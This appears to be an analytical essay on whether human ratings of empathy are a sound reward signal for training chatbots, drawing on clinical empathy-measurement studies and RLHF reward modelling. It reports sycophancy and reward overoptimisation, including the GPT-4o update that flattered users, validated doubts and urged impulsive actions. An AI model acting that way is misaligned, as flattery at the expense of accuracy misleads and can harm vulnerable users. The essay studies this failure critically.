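# Whether Rater-Judged Empathy Is a Valid Target for Training Conversational AI

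## What an empathy rating measures and how it enters training

Companies that build conversational AI train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Many users talk to these systems about illness, grief or thoughts of suicide, and in those conversations raters often prefer the reply that sounds more empathic. Developers therefore reward replies for sounding empathic, sometimes deliberately and sometimes only because they asked which reply was better. Whether that is wise depends on what these judgements measure. *Rater-judged empathy* means any score or preference that anyone gives when asked how empathic a reply is. It matters most in high-stakes conversations, where a bad reply can seriously harm the user.

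Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late on a Tuesday: "My scan report says 'suspicious'. The appointment isn't until Thursday, I can't stop shaking, and I don't want to wake my husband." The chatbot could reply briefly: "'Suspicious' means they need more tests to find out what it is. It doesn't mean they've found cancer. Two nights is a long time to carry that alone. Would he want you to wake him?" Or it could write three paragraphs of sympathy, calling her feelings completely valid and her honesty incredibly brave, telling her she is stronger than she knows, and promising support at every step of the way. This second reply doesn't mention the word "suspicious" or her husband.

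The woman herself could judge which reply is more empathic, and so could a woman who had the same scan last year, an oncology nurse, a contractor who compares replies all day, or another language model. They may well disagree even if they all judge carefully. Whether the question about the husband is perceptive or painful depends on the marriage, and only she knows what hers is like.

### The parts of empathy and the three vantage points

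Psychologists do not agree on a definition of empathy, as Elliott, Bohart and colleagues noted in *Empathy* (2011), a review of research on psychotherapists. They agree more about its parts. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* distinguishes three. Experience sharing means taking on another person's feelings and bodily states. Perspective-taking means attributing thoughts and feelings to someone and reasoning about how their situation produces them. Empathic concern is an emotionally tinged wish for the other person's welfare. According to *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, sharing a feeling and understanding a viewpoint rely on partly distinct brain networks, and an illness or a treatment can change one without changing the other.

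The long reply to the woman with the scan is nearly all concern and the short one is mostly understanding, so two careful raters can choose differently if they have different parts of empathy in mind. Clinicians often also require helpful action. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* (Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition in which doctors understand the patient's situation, communicate that understanding and check it, and then act on it helpfully. On that definition, explaining the word "suspicious" is part of empathy. The long reply has a lot of *warmth*, meaning caring, validating or reassuring wording, whether or not it reflects understanding.

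An empathy rating also depends on who gives it. In *The empathy cycle* (1981), the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described empathy as a sequence of three phases. In the first, resonance, a helper attends to someone and comes to feel and recognise what that person is going through. The helper then tries to show this understanding, and finally the other person becomes aware of it. A different person is well placed to judge each phase: the helper can report resonance, an observer can rate *expressed* empathy, and the client can rate *received* empathy.

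Understanding can be lost at any step. A therapist may understand perfectly but hesitate to interrupt, or say the right thing and be misheard. Barrett-Lennard therefore expected measures from different phases to "at best be moderately associated". Twelve years later, his *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993) reported that judges' ratings had usually correlated only weakly with clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. He did not think poor instruments could explain this, since each was reliable by itself. Elliott and colleagues called the same correlation moderate. Both accounts rely on a single review from 1977, so the size of the correlation was less certain than either description suggests.

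Barrett-Lennard also held that a helper expresses empathy only if the helper resonates with the client's experience. Merely mirroring the client's words in a concerned manner does not count. By this definition, a chatbot that feels nothing can never express empathy, however good its replies. This does not settle whether empathy ratings are a valid training target, because a user can feel understood by a text whatever lay behind it. Developers can still use ratings from observers and recipients. The helper's own account is weak evidence even when the helper is human. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathic participants said they were and how empathically they wrote, as scored by LLM judges (language models that rate replies in place of humans).

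### The instruments

Patients most often rate their practitioners with the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. It has ten questions about a consultation, such as whether the practitioner really listened and explained things clearly, each scored from one to five, for a maximum of 50. Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues (2017), in *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?*, pooled 64 groups of patients and found an average score of about 40. The Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy (JSPPPE) is a shorter questionnaire for the same purpose. Psychotherapy clients usually rate their therapists with the empathy scale of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, which also has a version for therapists to fill in.

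Observers rate empathy from recordings or text. Trained raters using the scales that Truax and Carkhuff published in 1967 listened to two to five minutes of a session and decided whether the therapist's response detracted from what the client had said, matched it or carried it further. EPITOME, a newer coding scheme for written support, scores emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration separately. Chatbot studies often use a single item from 1 to 5. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 online participants each rated four to eight replies to other people's posts on such an item, and every reply received at least four ratings.

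Even a recipient's rating is noisy. Matsuhisa and colleagues analysed the CARE scores that 252 patients gave nine doctors at a Japanese hospital, and about 90% of the variation was between patients of the same doctor. Distinguishing the doctors with a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean no noise, required 38 patients per doctor. This implies a reliability of about 0.1 for a single patient's score. Four strangers per reply seems few by comparison, though the strangers all read the same text, whereas the patients had different consultations.

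Readers cannot always tell from a score's name who did the judging. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of exercise-coaching chatbots, reports "perceived empathy", but the scores came from a language model that applied EPITOME to the transcripts. In one dataset in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the final labels came from outside annotators, although the people receiving the replies had already given their own ratings. The dataset's creators had 501 people record a difficult personal situation and later rate how heard the written replies made them feel. Another 1,449 annotators then estimated how understood, accepted and cared for each reply would make the person feel, and each final label was the average of two to four of these estimates.

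### Whose perception counts

The best argument for optimising such ratings is that empathy must be perceived to comfort anyone. Barrett-Lennard wrote that wholly unexpressed empathy can have no direct impact on the other person, and that the awareness of being understood should be most closely related to any benefit. On this view, the right thing to measure is perceived empathy rather than what a helper privately feels, and a rating is a record of perception. Raters know fear and illness from their own lives, so if most of them find a reply cold, the person who receives it probably will too. Raters can also judge a reply in seconds, whereas recovery takes months.

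All of this is persuasive, but strictly it supports relying on the *recipient's* perception, and an onlooker perceives only the text. The contractor cannot tell whether the woman has slept, what happened at her last scan, or how her husband takes bad news, and those facts decide whether a reply fits her. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how well outsiders identify a writer's emotions. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, or none, each post expressed. Outside annotators and language models then marked the same posts. Their agreement with the writers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 1 is perfect. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.32 and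 other annotators 0.28. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, reached 0.40.

Naming a writer's emotion is hard with so many categories, and it is a different task from rating a reply. But a rater has to identify the emotion to rate the reply, because someone who has misread the message cannot tell whether the reply answers it. A proxy rater stands in for the recipient and ought to do better than a stranger, for example because they have the same illness. The demographically similar annotators had only a small advantage, which suggests that a shared background closes only part of the gap.

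An experienced nurse may notice that a reply is misleading when the frightened person who receives it may welcome it. Received empathy is better evidence of how a reply felt, but it doesn't show whether the reply helped. In psychotherapy, clients' empathy ratings predict outcome slightly better than observers' ratings do, but Elliott and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

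### From a judgement to a training signal

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the standard procedure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs with a winner and a loser, which are called *preference data*. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their scoring form had entries for invented facts, violent content and harmful advice but none for empathy, so any taste they had for warm replies could enter the data only through their overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors had not written the prompts and could mistake what the real user wanted.

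The developer next trains a *reward model*, which learns from the preference data to give any reply a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of raters prefer the effusive reply to the woman with the scan, the best-fitting gap for that pair is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

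Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so no particular score means "empathic enough". The data also don't record why raters chose a reply. The gap is 0.85 whether they chose the effusive reply for its length or for its insight, and the reward model can separate the two only if other pairs happen to do so. The formula doesn't track which rater preferred which reply either. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, the scores rank replies by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. A reply that hardly anyone objects to can then outrank one that suits a particular person exactly, which is a weakness in a measure of empathy.

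Finally the developer trains the chatbot itself to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of replies has drifted from the starting model's. A higher β means a weaker penalty on drift. In the ideal solution, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), so a small gap in score can become a large gap in frequency when β is high.

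Some developers explicitly reward empathy. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on Barrett-Lennard's cycle. An LLM judge gives one score for how well the chatbot's written analysis grasps the user's state, another for how well the reply expresses this, and a third for how the user would receive it. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them lowers it sharply, and a penalty discourages padding and flattery. This is a more careful target than a single item rated from 1 to 5, but all three scores come from an LLM observer, which can only estimate how the user would receive the reply.

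### A valid measure and a valid target

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after and nothing else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two ways a measure can fall short. It can cover only part of its subject, as an empathy item does if raters take it to mean warmth alone. It can also respond to irrelevant features, and the guidelines give fluency and verbosity as examples. Recipients' ratings have this second problem too. In one early review that Elliott and colleagues cite, clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated at 0.53 with their ratings of the therapist's positive regard, so feeling understood is hard to separate from feeling liked. Howick and colleagues found average CARE scores of about 43 for consultations of ten minutes or more and 35 for shorter ones. Raters could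 be biased towards length, or empathy could take time, and we can't tell which from the surveys.

*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a measure predicts the result that matters, such as recovery. To check it, researchers give people the test, measure the result independently in the same people, and correlate the two (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A rating that mixed empathy with general likeability might still predict recovery well if likeable therapists also kept their clients coming back.

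Both checks use existing replies, but training produces new ones. Among replies that people write, length and kind phrases may be fair signs of empathy, because someone who has paid attention tends to have more to say and to say it with more care. A model trained to raise the score can produce both without the attention. The correlation that made the rating informative then disappears, even though the raters have not changed.

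Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define *overoptimisation* as the regime in which a proxy score, here the reward model's, rises while the true reward falls. They class it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric loses its value once people optimise for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model instead of human raters to supply the labels, so that the true score could be measured alongside the learned one. As the chatbot drifted from its starting point, the true score first rose and later fell. Adding a penalty for drift restrained the drift but brought no measurable gain in true score for a given amount of it.

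More data helps, but slowly. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the permitted drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, like the earlier ones, also leave out the hardest problem with empathy, systematic rater error, because the gold model generated the labels and only random noise could make them wrong. If human raters consistently mistake effusiveness for understanding, more comparisons only train the reward model to reproduce that mistake more accurately.

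Recipients' approval can also fail as a training target. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, went wrong after the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were often useful as a measure, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. As part of the target, and in combination with other changes, they weakened the main reward, which had held *sycophancy* (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice) in check. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of release. Because the company had changed several things at once, the failure cannot be attributed to the ratings alone. Still, these ratings came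 from recipients, so using recipients instead of onlookers does not by itself make a rating safe to optimise.

A rating therefore has to pass three tests before it makes a sound target. First, it should track what the recipient experiences, which researchers can check by having recipients and onlookers judge the same replies. Second, it should not depend on features other than empathy, which they can check by changing a reply's length or wording while holding fixed the understanding it shows of the user. Third, it should still predict benefit to users after a developer has optimised a model for it. A rating can pass one test and fail another, since onlookers might misjudge how a reply felt to its recipient but still identify the replies that help. For training, the third test is decisive. It also takes the most resources, because researchers have to train a model on the rating and follow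 real users long enough to see whether they are better off.

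## Patients, observers and examiners rating the same consultation

Medical researchers were comparing patients' ratings of empathy with observers' ratings long before people were asked to rate chatbots. Health services publish patients' opinions of their doctors, and medical schools want to grade their students' empathy, so both need to know whose judgement they can rely on. Researchers usually film a consultation, ask the patient for a score and show the recording to an observer. The observer hears the whole exchange and sees both faces, so they generally have more information than a contractor who compares two written replies.

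### Filmed visits to doctors

In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) filmed family doctors at 13 English practices. Straight after their appointments, 529 patients answered seven questions about how good the doctor had been at such things as listening, explaining tests and treating them with care and concern. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Unhappy patients were rare, even though the researchers had picked practices with poor survey results, so they selected the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores and another 28 at random from those in which every answer was "good" or "very good". Four doctors who taught communication skills then watched these 56 recordings and scored each consultation from 0 to 10.

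The correlation between patients' and clinicians' scores was 0.29, just short of statistical significance. In the third of consultations that the clinicians rated highest, 15 of 18 patients gave the doctor a score of 75 or more. In the third they rated lowest, 11 of 19 patients gave a score below 75, and individual scores ranged from "poor" to "very good". A high score from the clinicians was a fair sign of a satisfied patient, but a low one was weak evidence of how the patient felt. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who trains a model towards observers' high scores. However, 68% of all patients in the sample gave 75 or more, so a rating in the clinicians' top third raised the chance of such a score only to 83%. Filling half the sample with unhappy patients also tends to strengthen a correlation, so an ordinary run of appointments might show a weaker one.

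The two groups had used different questionnaires, which could have produced some of the disagreement. *The Evaluation of Physicians' Communication Skills From Multiple Perspectives* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2018) removed that difference by having the same four clinicians also answer the patients' seven questions. On the 55 recordings with complete data, the correlation between the clinicians' and patients' scores was 0.35, so the choice of questionnaire explained little of the disagreement.

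Two studies from Austin, Texas, found even less agreement. Brown, Chng and colleagues (2023), in *There is Little or No Association Between Independently Assessed Communication Strategies*, analysed 112 filmed visits to 12 clinicians who treated bone, joint and muscle problems. Patients rated the clinician's empathy on the Jefferson scale (JSPPPE), and two communication scholars rated how effectively the clinician communicated. The odds of a high empathy rating from the patient were slightly better when the scholars' scores were higher, but the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 1.1, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3). If that is the change per point, as is usual, five extra points on the scholars' 36-point scale would raise the odds by about 60%. The scholars' total scores had a reliability of 0.92, so careless scoring can't explain the weak association.

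Ponce, Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Does Communication Effectiveness Assessed by Communication Scholars Correlate with Patient Perception*, repeated the analysis with a different instrument in case the scholars' scale had distorted the earlier result. Three trained observers scored 108 filmed visits, and this time their scores had no association with patient-rated empathy. Ponce and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding of no correlation, which slightly overstates the earlier result.

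In both Texan studies, however, patients judged empathy while observers judged communication. The scale that Brown and colleagues used, as *Simulated patient's feedback to improve communication skills of clerkship students* describes it, has items on introducing oneself, speaking audibly, asking open questions and using clear language, but only one on reflecting empathy towards the patient's feelings. A surgeon could do well on nearly all of these items and still strike a patient as cold, so the Texan results count against communication checklists more than against empathy ratings.

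Surchat, Carrard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes*, used films of 61 primary care doctors in Switzerland, each with four patients. Coders calculated how much of the doctor's speech consisted of empathy, concern, reassurance or telling the patient that a reaction was understandable. Observers also rated the doctor on a nine-item empathy scale that covered warmth and understanding. The patients did not rate empathy, but they reported their satisfaction, their trust in the doctor and whether the consultation could have been better. Neither observer measure predicted any of these three outcomes.

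A computed measure of how closely the pitch of the two voices rose and fell together predicted all of them. The estimates were very uncertain. For consultation quality, the odds ratio was 11.7, with an interval from 3.1 to 43.6. Patients who were already at ease may also have been the ones who adjusted their voices. If the result holds up, part of what patients respond to in a consultation doesn't appear in a transcript, and a written reply can't provide it because it has no pitch.

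Some apparent disagreement between patients and observers comes from how survey responses are assigned to doctors. *Do HCAHPS doctor communication scores reflect the communication skills of the attending* (2017) compared 28 hospital doctors' scores on a national patient survey with observers' scores from three bedside encounters per doctor. Across 1,003 survey responses, the correlation was only 0.10. But the hospital credited each response to one doctor, even though many patients had seen several. When the researchers excluded patients treated by more than one of these doctors, observed empathy correlated at 0.44 with the patients' overall communication scores and at 0.52 with their scores for respect. These figures are rough because the study had only 28 doctors and tested several combinations, and the interval around 0.44 runs from 0.08 to 0.70. They also concern each doctor's average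 over different encounters, so they don't show that a patient and an observer would agree about a particular conversation.

Clinicians' ratings of themselves are the least informative. When the doctors in the English study answered the same seven questions about their own appointments, their scores correlated at 0.01 with the patients' and at −0.01 with the trained raters'. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) compared the self-ratings of 51 Brazilian doctors with ratings from 945 of their patients. It found no significant correlation between total scores, though doctors who considered themselves good at taking the patient's perspective tended to get somewhat higher ratings from patients (a correlation of 0.30). In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced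 Cancer Consultations*, patients' and oncologists' ratings correlated at 0.12, and patients rated their oncologists far higher (85 on average) than the oncologists rated themselves (62). *Physician Self-Assessed Empathy Does Not Correlate with Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy* (Dekker, Keulen and colleagues, 2019) reported the same lack of correlation in orthopaedics.

### Simulated patients and their examiners

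Raters agree more in medical schools, where the patient is usually a *simulated patient*, an actor who plays a patient in an examination or training session. Students move through timed stations, each with a set task such as explaining a diagnosis. Wright, McKendree and colleagues (2014), in *Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy*, had an examiner and the actor independently rate the empathy of 133 final-year students from 1 to 5 at four stations. The average rating was 3.69 from examiners and 3.64 from actors. The intraclass correlation, which is lower when raters differ in strictness or rank students differently, was 0.65.

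The actor and the examiner agreed most (0.75) when students had to respond to concerns about a colleague, and least (0.50) when students assessed a patient's risk of suicide, the task where a misjudged response could do the most damage. The confidence intervals for these two stations do not overlap, but the suicide station did not clearly differ from the one on explaining a cancer diagnosis (0.60).

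The actors and examiners had good reason to agree, since both had been trained on the same written description of each grade and the actors had taught at the school for years. An experienced actor who knows the standard for a five is in some ways a second examiner. The actor is the person being spoken to, but isn't waiting for a biopsy result, as a real patient might be.

In *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2026) also found moderate agreement. Each of 56 students in Geneva spent 18 minutes with a simulated patient who had worrying symptoms and a stressful new job. The actor gave the student a global empathy score from 1 to 10 and filled in the Jefferson scale, and a teacher of communication skills did the same from the recording. Their global scores correlated at 0.44 and their Jefferson scores at 0.63. *Validation of a Modified Jefferson Scale of Empathy for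 Observers* reports a similar correlation of 0.45 between simulated patients' scores and the average of four observers' scores.

To see what influenced the scores, Hepner and colleagues then counted how often a student acknowledged or empathised with something the patient had expressed, which happened fewer than two times per conversation on average. They also scored non-verbal behaviour such as posture, head movement and tone of voice.

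| Correlation with | Actor's global score | Observer's global score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal empathy | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Non-verbal behaviour | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The observer probably gave more weight to visible signs of empathy than the actors who received them did, but it is doubtful that the difference was as large as it appears. The same observer had also scored the non-verbal behaviour and helped to calibrate the coding of the verbal responses, so a good overall impression of a student could have raised both the codes and the global score. On the Jefferson scale, the figures for verbal empathy were also much closer together, at 0.34 for the actors and 0.41 for the observer.

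The CARE measure produced a less favourable result. *CARECOS study* (Dufayet, Piot and colleagues, 2024) had examiners and simulated patients complete it at the same time for 129 students. The examiners gave lower scores, and agreement was moderate overall and poor on some items. Dufayet and colleagues judged this agreement unsatisfactory. Some of the simulated patients were teachers and others were members of the public. The gap was wider when a teacher played the patient, although teachers might be expected to think more like examiners. There were only four groups of each kind, so a few generous individuals may explain the difference. Still, a shared professional background evidently doesn't guarantee that a simulated patient and an observer will agree. CARE also covers the patient's own experience of the consultation, which an examiner has to guess.

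### Reluctance, ceilings and noise

In these studies, onlookers' empathy scores for a single consultation correlate with real patients' scores at about 0.3 at best. The correlation between onlookers' and simulated patients' scores is mostly between 0.4 and 0.65. A correlation of 0.3 means that one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Patients and onlookers may perceive empathy more similarly than this suggests, because several flaws in the scores could lower the correlation.

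One possible explanation is that patients are reluctant to criticise. Burt and colleagues consider this the most plausible reason why some patients gave high scores to consultations that clinicians thought poor. They cite earlier research in which users of community mental health services made allowances for bad care instead of reporting it, and in which orthopaedic patients who felt dependent on the staff came to see their experiences more positively. If every patient added 20 points, the gap between patients' and clinicians' average scores would widen, but the correlation would not change. Reluctance lowers the correlation only if some patients are more reluctant than others, which is likely, but Burt and colleagues did not measure this in their own patients. This kind of reluctance may matter less for chatbot users, who have no next appointment with a clinician they have criticised.

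Patients' scores also bunch at the top of the scale. Across all appointments in the English study, 63% of patients gave the doctor the maximum, and in the Swiss study between 47% and 84% did, depending on the question. When most people give full marks, a scale can't separate a good consultation from an excellent one. Surchat and colleagues had to reduce each answer to "top score" or "anything less", which discards information and makes a real association harder to detect. Observers' scales suffer less from this. According to *Communication Quality Analysis* (2022), the instrument that Ponce and colleagues later used showed no such ceiling, so any bunching in their data was probably on the patients' side. A ceiling hides differences among happy patients, but it doesn't turn a bad experience into a perfect score, so it can't explain why some patients gave high marks to consultations that clinicians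 rated in the bottom third. Those patients either held back their criticism or were content with something the clinicians disliked.

Noise is the easiest explanation to quantify. If two scores contain random error, their correlation understates the correlation between the things they measure, and the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

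A weak observed correlation between patients' and observers' scores is compatible with a fairly strong real one, because unreliable scoring lowers the correlation. Suppose a patient's score has a reliability of 0.5, an observer's has 0.7, and the two correlate at 0.30. Correcting for this unreliability gives 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.51. Even if the patient and the observer perceived exactly the same thing, scores this noisy could not correlate above 0.59.

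In the 2016 English study, the four clinicians' average rating had a reliability of 0.77. Correcting for that alone raises its correlation with the patients' ratings from 0.29 to 0.33, which is roughly what an unlimited number of such clinicians would have reached. A single clinician, with a reliability of about 0.46, would be expected to reach about 0.22. Adding raters therefore helps up to a point, but the remaining gap comes from the patients' ratings or from real differences of opinion.

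It is hard to decide how much to correct for unreliability in the patients' ratings, because only one patient attended each consultation. Reliability is high if it is measured by how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another. Bernardo and colleagues found 0.88 for the Jefferson scale, and a similar value would raise the English correlation to only 0.35. A reliability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.47. The Japanese figure of about 0.1 for a single patient's CARE score would raise it above 1, which is impossible. That figure is the wrong one to use when the patient and the observer are judging the same consultation, because it measures how well one patient's score indicates a doctor's general level and treats every real difference between consultations as noise.

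The 945 patients in Bernardo and colleagues' study rated the same doctors on both the Jefferson scale and CARE, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.56. So two respected questionnaires share only about a third of their variation, even when the same person completes both about the same doctor. Against that benchmark, the correlation of 0.35 between a patient and a panel of clinicians looks less like a failure, and the 0.63 in Geneva looks good.

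Averaging over many patients would remove much of the noise. In a simulation by Burt and colleagues, the correlation reached 0.97 once each doctor had 30 patient scores. But the simulation assumed that patients' scores vary at random within a range whose lower limit rises with the doctor's skill, so a high correlation was bound to appear. In the American hospitals, doctors averaged about 36 survey responses each, and the real correlation, even after the exclusions, was about half the simulated one. Averages are also more useful for ranking doctors than for training a chatbot, because a reward model has to score a single reply to a single person.

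Even after all these corrections, some of the disagreement is probably real. A patient knows whether this doctor was kind to them last year and whether they got what they came for, which the film doesn't show, while the observer knows what the doctor failed to ask. Burt and colleagues say they used the clinicians to represent professional norms, not as better judges than the patients.

Neither patients' nor observers' ratings can serve as a gold standard. Patients may excuse poor communication, and observers can be idiosyncratic. In the validation of the observers' Jefferson scale, three of the four raters agreed closely (0.81 to 0.84), but the fourth differed so much that agreement among all four fell to 0.57. Simulated patients also have biases. *Exploring empathy and patient-centered communication behaviors of third-year medical students* (2025) describes an earlier study in which simulated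 patients rated female students above male students and gave Black men the lowest empathy scores. An observer's rating provides some information about what the patient experienced, but far too little to replace the patient's own rating. Which of the two better predicts recovery is a separate question.

### Marks for voiced empathy

Medical examinations are the nearest human precedent for training a chatbot on empathy ratings, because they give students a reason to produce whatever earns the mark. Putting empathy into words seems to earn it. In *Assessing the empathy of medical students during medical interview training in Japan*, Harada, Hirayama and colleagues asked simulated patients about fifth-year students. The item that correlated most strongly with whether a student seemed empathic was "The student used phrases to express empathy." Open-ended questions and attentiveness at the start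 of the interview also correlated with it, but less strongly.

Real patients may care less about empathic phrases. In *Which clinician responses to emotion*, researchers selected 138 patients from 1,817 encounters, 69 who had rated their care as low in quality and 69 who had rated it highly, and coded how the clinician responded whenever the patient showed emotion. They concluded that patients may prefer responses that show the clinician is engaged, "with or without expressions of empathy". The two studies differ in country, method and the experience of the people being rated, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is right, students who practise on actors are learning to say things that real patients don't need.

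Wright and colleagues found that students with higher empathy marks from the acted stations also lost fewer points in separate, longer examinations with real patients, where different examiners marked them. The correlation with points lost was −0.38, or −0.29 without one extreme student. There was no such relationship at the stations that tested practical procedures, so the empathy mark was not simply a measure of how good the students were. This is evidence that the marks carry over from one setting to another, and it counts against critics' objection that the acted encounter is too artificial to measure empathy at all. The actors' scores counted towards the empathy mark, but only examiners marked the longer examinations, so the comparison doesn't show what the real patients thought.

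This evidence doesn't show that the empathy scores would hold up if they counted towards students' results. Wright and colleagues collected them only for research and feedback, and the examinations in Geneva and in the CARECOS study were for practice. The students were hardly naive, since the older ones in Geneva were a month away from a licensing examination that assesses communication, but they had little to gain from these scores.

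When the marks do count, many teachers fear that students will learn a few stock phrases ("that must be very difficult for you") and insert them wherever the marking scheme expects empathy. The evidence that this happens is mostly qualitative and comes from students' and teachers' reports. Wright and colleagues avoided questionnaires in which students rate their own empathy, partly because students soon learn which answers will get them through. Spoken phrases are only slightly harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and neither Wright and colleagues nor Hepner and colleagues tested whether actors and examiners still agree about students who have rehearsed for the mark.

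## Which empathy ratings predict whether therapy works

Patients and observers often disagree about how empathic a clinician was, but researchers can check whose ratings better predict recovery. Psychotherapy researchers have compared empathy ratings with clients' outcomes since the 1960s. In 2011 Elliott and colleagues pooled 57 of these studies, covering 3,599 clients in 59 groups. The clients had real clinical problems and attended at least three sessions on average. Outcomes included depression scores, abstinence from drinking, ratings of how much a client had changed and, in some studies, ratings of how well a single session had gone.

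### Correlations with outcome

Across all the groups, empathy and outcome had a correlation of 0.31. The figure depended on whose judgement a study had used:

| Source of the empathy score | Number of results | Average correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 38 | 0.32 |
| Observers | 27 | 0.25 |
| Therapists | 11 | 0.20 |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | 0.08 |

To measure empathic accuracy, researchers ask the therapist to fill in a questionnaire about symptoms or personality as they think the client would, then check how closely the answers match the client's own. Nobody rates the therapist. Clients' ratings of empathy predicted outcome significantly better than empathic accuracy did, but not significantly better than observers' ratings did.

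*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to 82 samples and 6,138 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy did. Clients' ratings were again the best predictor, according to a summary by Mad in America, a website that reports critically on psychiatry.

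A correlation of 0.28 means that differences in empathy account for roughly 8% of the variation in outcome (0.28 squared). If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 59% of clients whose therapist was in the more empathic half would do better than the median client, compared with 41% of the other clients. This advantage is modest, but few things in psychotherapy predict outcome much better. Elliott and colleagues cite an estimate that the specific method of treatment accounts for between 1% and 8% of the variation. The choice of rater matters even less, since the 59% becomes 60% when clients rate empathy and 58% when observers do.

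The best evidence for observers' ratings is that they predicted outcome almost as well as clients' ratings did, even though observers usually heard only a few minutes of a session and had no relationship with the therapist to bias their judgement. Observers may also have noticed things that clients missed. If clients' and observers' ratings correlate at 0.3 in therapy, as they roughly do in medical consultations, the two together would explain about 13% of the variation in outcome, compared with 10% for clients' ratings alone.

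However, these observers had little in common with contractors who compare chatbot replies. Most used the Truax and Carkhuff scales, usually after training. Elliott and colleagues also counted supervisors as observers. In one study of a programme for problem drinkers, supervisors' empathy ratings correlated at 0.82 with outcome, which is implausibly high for a pure measure of empathy. The supervisors may have heard from the therapists how the clients were getting on. Results also varied widely between studies, and chance explains less than a third of the variation among the observers' figures. A developer therefore can't infer from the average of 0.25 what to expect from new raters using a new scale.

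The low figure for accuracy suggests that a client can benefit from feeling understood by a therapist who could not have predicted the client's answers, which would count against the idea that empathy works through understanding. But the figure rests on only five results, and guessing how someone would complete a personality questionnaire is a poor test of following what they say. Newer studies, which compare therapists' and clients' accounts of the client's emotions in each session, give more support to accuracy. *Therapists' empathic accuracy toward their clients' emotions* (2019) found that when therapists misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client reported worse symptoms at the next session. *Is empathic accuracy enough?*, which followed 81 clients and 50 therapists, found that clients rated sessions higher when the therapist had judged their negative emotions accurately, but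 accuracy about positive emotions made no difference. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings don't contradict each other, but they don't clearly confirm each other either.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that empathy caused clients to improve. Clients may rate their therapist highly because they are already recovering. The risk is greatest when the same person supplies both scores. In *Therapist Emotion and Emotional Change With Clients*, 69 clients rated the therapist's empathy and the quality of the session across 593 sessions, and higher empathy ratings predicted higher quality ratings. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found that patients' ratings of their oncologist's empathy predicted their anxiety after the consultation, their satisfaction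 and their emotional well-being, while the oncologists' ratings of themselves predicted none of these. A patient in good spirits may have answered every question more generously. Still, the 2011 correlation can't reflect satisfaction alone, because satisfaction measures supplied only 6% of the results.

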